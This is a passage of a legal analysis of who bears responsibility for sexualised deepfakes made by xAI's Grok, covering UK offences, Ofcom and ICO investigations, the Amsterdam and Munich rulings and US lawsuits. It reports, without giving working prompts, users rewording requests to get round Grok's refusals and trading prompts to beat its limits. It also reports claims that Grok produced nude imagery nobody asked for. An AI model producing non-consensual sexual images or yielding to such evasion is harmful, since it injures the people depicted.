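SpaceXSI's latest public statement contains material for both kinds of defence. Responding in November to lawsuits by two American states, the company blamed people who violated its terms and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", as Silverman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. It also said it had "acted promptly" to tighten its protections and kept testing them. The claim about its protections is the relevant one under section 66I. Blaming users helps the company only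 if it shows that the safeguards were hard to get round.

A prosecution would also face practical obstacles. Section 66I applies to acts abroad by UK nationals and by bodies formed under UK law. SpaceXSI is an American company, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that it supplies Grok in England whenever somebody uses it there. Nobody has reported a charge against SpaceXSI under the section, and the company could not be charged under it for anything it did in January.

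### What the Online Safety Act requires of X

The Online Safety Act mainly regulates services where users can encounter each other's content, along with search engines and pornography sites. X must assess the risk of illegal content on its platform and take proportionate measures to stop people encountering the most serious kinds, which include intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. It must also limit how long such content stays up, remove it swiftly once aware of it, and give users an easy way to report it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

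These duties cover an AI-generated picture if users share it with each other or find it through a search. They generally do not cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one user in a private exchange, though if the picture is pornographic, the service must keep children from seeing it. For that reason, Ofcom (2026) said in February that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service". It was looking at how X had handled the spread of the pictures on its platform and considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks.

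Ofcom uses the term "user-generated" for content that users share with each other, whoever or whatever made it, so a Grok picture that people share on X can count. The classification determines whether X has to police the picture. It doesn't confirm that the user is the author, though SpaceXSI might argue that it does.

Asato cannot sue under the Online Safety Act. Her solicitor, Audibert, told Computer Weekly that it gives no "private rights of redress" to people affected by a breach. Parliament designed the Act to be enforced by a regulator, Ofcom, which says its job is to judge whether services have taken appropriate steps to protect people. The government's *Online Safety Act new criminal offences circular* describes the platforms' duties as being about systems and processes. X could comply with those duties and still fail to stop a particular picture, so one victim cannot easily prove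 a breach from what happened to her. The duties would also be of limited use to Asato because they fall on X, which she is not suing.

### The investigations by Ofcom and the ICO

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation on 12 January. In February it announced that its staff would test X and Grok using Ofcom's own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation.

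The investigation was still open in early December. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows that Ofcom narrowed it on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts could reach age-restricted pornography without proving that the user was an adult. X fixed this, and Ofcom said the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom had not announced a provisional decision against X, which it must do before making a final one. It hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

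The ICO's investigation is closer to Asato's case. It covers how X and X.AI LLC, the company she is suing, developed and deployed Grok. The ICO said in February that it would examine their legal bases for using people's data, their "technical design choices" and their safeguards. Asato complains about the same matters. The ICO can impose a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

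The ICO's decision to investigate is weak evidence of what it will conclude. The regulator presumably thinks that X.AI may be a controller, consistently with its guidance on generative AI, but it said in February that it had not reached a view on whether either company broke the law. It does not appear to have announced any findings since. In October the ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. He was talking about AI agents, not Grok, but the remark suggests that the ICO would not readily accept an argument that nobody at the company chose a particular picture.

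Therefore, neither regulator has decided how to divide responsibility between users and the companies. A finding by the ICO would not bind the High Court, but it could give Asato evidence about Grok's design that she has so far struggled to get.

### Whether punishing users excuses the company

The argument that these laws favour SpaceXSI rests mostly on timing. Parliament made suppliers criminally liable only in June 2026, and Ofcom had admitted in February that it could not investigate how standalone Grok made images. The company could argue that Parliament would not have needed a new offence if suppliers were already responsible, and that a judge should not use privacy law to fill the gap that existed in January.

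But creating and requesting an intimate image were not offences in January either. If a new offence implies that nobody was responsible before it, then the users who asked for pictures of Asato were not responsible for making them, and SpaceXSI cannot blame them. The better explanation is that Parliament added criminal penalties where civil law already applied. The UK GDPR required controllers to build data protection into their systems long before Grok could generate images.

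Parliament's other choices also suggest that a user and a company can both be responsible for the same picture, as they can in civil law. The Online Safety Act introduced both the offence of sharing intimate images and the duties on platforms. The Sexual Offences Act now contains adjacent offences of creating, requesting and supplying, and a user's guilt is no defence for a supplier. Supplying carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison, while the maximum for creating or requesting is less than one year. If a company commits the supplying offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is also guilty.

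Asato still has to satisfy the separate tests for data protection and misuse of private information, so this does not prove that SpaceXSI is liable to her. SpaceXSI can fairly point out that Parliament gave suppliers a defence if they take all reasonable steps, which suggests that it did not want them to be responsible for every picture a determined user manages to get. A judge could take a similar view under Article 25, but SpaceXSI would then have to defend its own conduct in January as well as criticise its users' conduct.

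## The same argument in Dutch, German and American courts

Courts outside the UK have heard the argument that Grok's users, not its maker, produce the images. The case closest to Asato's is in Amsterdam, where Offlimits sued the same company, relying on the GDPR. A German court has rejected a similar argument from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In the United States, Grok's maker uses the argument both to defend itself and to sue its users.

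### The Amsterdam ruling

According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), xAI and two companies behind X agreed with Offlimits that Grok should not undress real people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material. The parties disagreed about whether the companies had done enough to stop it. The companies pointed to their terms and to safeguards they had added on 4 and 20 January. They said that it was technically impossible to guarantee 100 per cent compliance, and that it is the user who generates the picture and "uses Grok as a tool".

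Offlimits tested the safeguards on 9 March, three days before the hearing. It gave Grok a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him undressing slowly, with his trousers coming down. Grok made a video that included the man's face, without checking whether he had agreed. The judge found provisionally that the video infringed his data protection rights and his privacy.

The companies did not dispute that Grok had processed the man's personal data, which would make it awkward for SpaceXSI to argue in London that a fake picture contains no personal data. The prompt also described most of what the video was meant to show, so the ruling does not depend on Grok having added anything.

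The companies replied that they had since tried the same prompts and that Grok on X had refused them. They may have fixed the weakness within days, or Grok may not always respond to the same request the same way. The judge still had doubts about the safeguards, partly because they apparently did not cover the standalone Grok app. The companies also insisted that nobody could use Grok to make child sexual abuse material, but they had not tested prompts that gave a child's age because such prompts were prohibited.

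The judge dealt with the argument about users in a single paragraph, reasoning that xAI was the appropriate party to prevent unlawful images because it controlled what Grok could do as an image generator. The court could therefore order xAI to prevent them "irrespective of whether the defendants are independently liable" alongside the users.

Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, accurately summarised the ruling as requiring the companies to prevent unlawful outputs even though third parties write the prompts. But the judge did not decide whether the companies would have to pay damages for those outputs, which Offlimits had not requested. The judge also called xAI an "internet intermediary", a phrase SpaceXSI could quote in London, since an intermediary normally carries material that somebody else has made.

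The judge also held that non-consensual undressing images breach the GDPR, and found it plausible that the companies had unlawfully and culpably contributed to a climate of online abuse.

The judge treated xAI as a data controller only when deciding whether the Dutch court had jurisdiction. That finding relied on xAI's privacy policy for Europe, which named xAI as the controller of the personal data of people living in the Netherlands. The judge did not examine who decided why and how Grok altered a particular photograph, so the ruling adds little to *Russmedia* on that issue.

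The privacy policy may be more useful to Asato than the judge's reasoning. If SpaceXSI's policy includes the same statement about people in the UK, she could use it against any argument that the company was not a controller. SpaceXSI could answer that a privacy policy mainly describes what a company does with its customers' data, not with data about strangers in their photographs. Nothing in the Amsterdam ruling suggests that the companies argued this there.

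### The Dutch order and its limits

The court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images in which Grok has wholly or partly undressed people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. It also banned child sexual abuse material, and barred the X companies from offering Grok on X for as long as Grok broke these rules. xAI has to pay €100,000 for each day it doesn't comply, up to €10 million. The other two companies each face the same daily penalty and limit.

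Jahangir described this as the first European ruling to impose a binding injunction on an AI image generator over non-consensual sexualised content. In a statement the next day, Offlimits (2026) said that the ban applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live. The ban may have that effect in practice if the company can comply only by changing Grok for everyone. But the order protects people who live in the Netherlands, and Asato could not enforce it over pictures of herself.

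The Amsterdam judge answered the objection that nobody can guarantee a perfect filter by pointing to the companies' own claim that Grok could no longer make these images. If that was true, they would pay no penalty. An English judge might be more cautious, because companies that breached the order would risk contempt of court, whereas the three companies in Amsterdam faced a daily penalty with an upper limit.

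These were summary proceedings, a fast Dutch procedure for urgent cases. A single judge held one hearing and ruled two weeks later. Offlimits only had to show reasonable doubts about the safeguards, rather than prove its case as it would at a full trial. The findings would not bind a court that later heard the whole dispute. The press has not reported an appeal.

### GEMA v OpenAI

The Munich Regional Court's November 2025 ruling in *GEMA v OpenAI* deals more directly with who is responsible for what a model produces. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics when asked simple questions, such as what the words of a song were. OpenAI argued that users produce the output by entering prompts, so they were responsible for any infringement in it.

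The court held that OpenAI was responsible, not the users. The prompts were simple and did not contain the lyrics. OpenAI had chosen the training data and had designed and operated the models, which generated the specific content of the answers. The judgment was not final when the court issued it, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

A request to put a woman in a bikini is about as simple as a request for the words of a song, and in both cases the system supplies nearly all of the result. SpaceXSI could point out that Grok's users usually gave it a photograph, while ChatGPT's users gave it only a title. The German case also concerned lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised during training, whereas Grok could alter a photograph of Asato without having memorised anything about her.

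The court's emphasis on simple prompts suggests that a developer might do better against a user who had worked hard to get a prohibited result. xAI says a user in South Carolina did this.

### xAI's lawsuit against Terry Harwood

In July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood in a federal court in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which the company calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". Harwood also faces criminal charges, and had not publicly responded to the lawsuit when Stanciuc reported it.

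xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts under false identities and used misleading prompts to turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images. It says that Grok refused his requests because they broke its moderation rules, and that he kept changing the wording to get round the refusals. The company wants damages and a permanent ban on his using the platform.

If these allegations are true, the user-responsibility argument is strongest in Harwood's case, because he knew that Grok was meant to refuse and worked to get around its refusals. Nobody has reported anything similar about the people who targeted Asato. But the allegations fit poorly with the phrase "subject to user control", because a tool wholly under Harwood's control would not have refused him. On xAI's own account, its system and the user both determined what Grok produced.

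The lawsuit is mainly about the contract between xAI and its user. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, xAI relies on a clause that requires users to cover its losses and legal costs from claims over their outputs. The clause cannot stop a victim from suing the company, and by relying on it, xAI assumes that a victim might. Harwood could lose without any court deciding that users alone are responsible for what Grok makes.

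The terms that xAI quotes against Harwood could also affect Asato's case. They forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering a person's likeness to show them in an intimate or sexual context. That is broader than the ban on pornographic likenesses, and on an ordinary reading it would cover a realistic bikini picture made from a photograph of a clothed woman. The reporting does not establish whether the rule was in force when SpaceXSI reviewed the images of Asato, or whether such a picture was among those it left up. If both are true, the company would have trouble explaining why it applied its terms to the video but not to the picture.

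xAI also says that in 2026 it has suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the US centre that handles suspected child sexual abuse material, leading to at least 244 arrests. These are its own figures. They show that the company can detect some prohibited requests and act on them, but the reports concern children, so they say little about how it treats sexual images of adults. Another lawsuit, which Techdirt also describes, alleges that one of xAI's reports included only the original photograph of a girl and none of the thousands of images that her stepfather had made from it with Grok.

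xAI may find it hard to enforce its terms against some users. In a separate privacy case, a federal judge in California ruled that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. That ruling was about a clause requiring users to sue in Texas, but a user could make the same objection to a promise to cover the company's losses. By late November the company had nevertheless brought at least three federal lawsuits against users, as AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reported.

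### American victims who blame the design

Many of the people suing Grok's maker in the United States say, as Asato does, that the company's own decisions caused the harm. Ashley St. Clair, who sued in New York in January, alleges that Grok made sexualised images of her, including one from a photograph taken when she was 14, Newsday reported. She argues that Grok is "unreasonably dangerous as designed" and that what it generates and publishes is "xAI's own creation", The Verge reported.

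The second argument responds to Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided, even after the service receives a complaint. UK law has no such general immunity, only the much narrower hosting defence.

American claimants concentrate on design partly because a complaint about a defective product may avoid Section 230 immunity, while a complaint about publication would not. Asato does not face that obstacle, so she can complain about both design and publication.

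xAI responded to St. Clair by suing her in Texas for breach of its terms, which it says required her to bring her case there. She called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). In January the New York judge refused to make an immediate order against the company, but told it to explain why she should not get one later, as Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026) reported. By July the judge had decided to send her case to Texas and refused to delay the move while she challenged it in a higher court, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). None of these rulings decided whether xAI or its users made the images.

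A proposed class action in California resembles Asato's case more closely. In Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 23 January, lawyers for an anonymous woman list safeguards that they say other developers use but xAI did not use properly. These include removing sexual material from the training data, paying outsiders to attack the system before its release, blocking dangerous prompts and checking finished pictures before anyone sees them. They also quote the system prompt's line about "no restrictions on adult sexual content" and stress that the @grok account itself posted the pictures publicly.

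The lawyers also allege that Grok's "spicy" mode almost always showed women topless, even when the user had not asked for nudity. In August 2025, they say, Grok gave a reporter topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift without a specific request to undress her. A user who selects a mode called "spicy" has asked for something sexual, so these allegations are weaker than proof that Grok added nudity to a neutral request. They also come from press reports about a different feature. But they make it more plausible that Grok pulled up Asato's clothing in the video without being told to.

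The complaint also gives figures for the share of Grok's images that were sexualised. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X in nine days. The *New York Times* estimated that at least 41 per cent were sexualised images of women, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate put the figure at 65 per cent, counting men and children as well. If either estimate is roughly right, sexualised images were a large share of @grok's output at the time, which weakens the comparison with a general tool that a few people misused. However, neither estimate shows how many of the people pictured had agreed.

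Another figure in the complaint helps the company more than the lawyers suggest. They say requests "did not slow down" after xAI restricted the feature to subscribers, and cite an estimate of 1,500 deepfakes an hour on 9 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated more than 11,000 an hour for the previous 11 days. The estimates may not measure the same things, but together they suggest a large fall. The lawyers also accept that the mid-January changes limited these images in the UK, which SpaceXSI could cite in arguing that Asato does not need an order.

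xAI tried to have the California case paused or moved to Texas. It argued that three of the victims had accepted X's terms by clicking a "Got it" button and continuing to use their accounts, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. The judge refused both requests, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. The company was using its terms against people whose photographs other users had altered, so in the US it does not invoke them only against those who write the prompts. The press has not reported any attempt to move Asato's claim to Texas.

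Another class action shows why it matters who runs the model. In March the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) sued xAI on behalf of three victims whose photographs people had turned into child sexual abuse material, partly through apps that licensed xAI's technology. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the lawyers later added Stability AI as a defendant in what appears to be the same case. People who download Stability's models can remove the restrictions more easily than Grok's users can, and Stability generally cannot see what they type. It can therefore argue that it had much less control over a particular image than SpaceXSI has over the images Grok makes.

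### The lawsuits by American states

Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. According to Silverman, Oregon alleges that the companies misrepresented Grok's safety features and failed to disclose known risks. Blaming users only partly answers this claim, because a company can mislead the public about its safeguards even if users are entirely to blame for the pictures.

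Virginia's complaint is more relevant to Asato's case because it concerns the company's motives. The state alleges that Musk chose a strategy built on sexual content to make Grok stand out and earn more money (The Record, *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images*, 2026). Evidence of such a strategy would help Asato show that the company, like Russmedia, had commercial purposes of its own. But these are so far only allegations, and AsiaOne notes that both states drew heavily on news reports.

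SpaceXSI blamed users who broke its terms, and answered that its protections are now "designed to refuse any request to generate explicit images of minors or real people". That makes it harder for the company to argue in the High Court that it could not design Grok to refuse such requests, though designing a system to refuse every request is different from promising that it always will. Virginia anticipates this answer by saying that users openly traded prompts to get round Grok's limits and that the companies did not promptly act on them.

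New Mexico sued on 1 December, according to *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026). The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of adults and children there, and that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the defendants. The state did not say in its announcement when those warnings came, and only warnings given before the feature's release could show what the company knew when it released it. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) quotes the attorney general, Raúl Torrez, as saying that technology companies cannot release a product that predictably hurts people and afterwards "claim they have no responsibility for what that product does".

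Reportedly, no court has ruled on the states' claims. In a separate case that the company brought with support from the US Justice Department, a federal judge refused in September to block Minnesota's ban on sexually explicit AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). The ruling left the law in force for the time being but did not decide who is responsible for images Grok had already made.

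### What weight an English judge could give these cases

None of these rulings binds the High Court. A judge can adopt a foreign court's reasoning if it is convincing, and is more likely to do so if the foreign court was interpreting the same words.

The Amsterdam ruling is the most relevant because it applied the GDPR, whose wording the UK largely kept, to the same company and product. It helps Asato most on the compliance order. The Dutch judge separated the power to order changes from the question of who must pay, and section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018 allows a similar separation. But that section requires an infringement of Asato's rights, and reasonable doubt about Grok's safeguards would not be enough to show one. The ruling would carry much less weight on damages, which the Dutch judge did not consider.

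Asato could not simply rely on the Dutch judge's findings about Grok. Under a rule dating from *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943), English judges generally do not treat another court's findings as evidence of the facts. She would have to produce Offlimits' test of 9 March herself or run new tests.

*GEMA v OpenAI* is a copyright case, so it does not help a court interpret "controller" or decide what counts as private information. It is useful for its reasoning about how far a short prompt determines the result. But an English judge already has *Getty v Stability* on that subject, with findings about an image generator, and would probably treat the German ruling as modest further support.

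The American cases have the least legal weight. Their rulings so far mostly concern where a case should proceed, and the states rely on consumer laws that Asato is not using. The cases are more likely to help her with facts. If American lawyers obtain internal documents about the system prompt, "spicy" mode or the decision to launch image editing, and these become public, she could ask SpaceXSI about them. She could also ask its witnesses how a tool "subject to user control" came to refuse Harwood's requests.

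An English judge would have little reason to follow an American ruling that Section 230 protects Grok's maker, because UK law contains no such immunity. A ruling for St. Clair could be more persuasive. Section 230 does not cover content that a company helped to create or develop, so a court rejecting the immunity on that ground would have to decide whether Grok's maker contributed to the images or merely passed on what its users had supplied.
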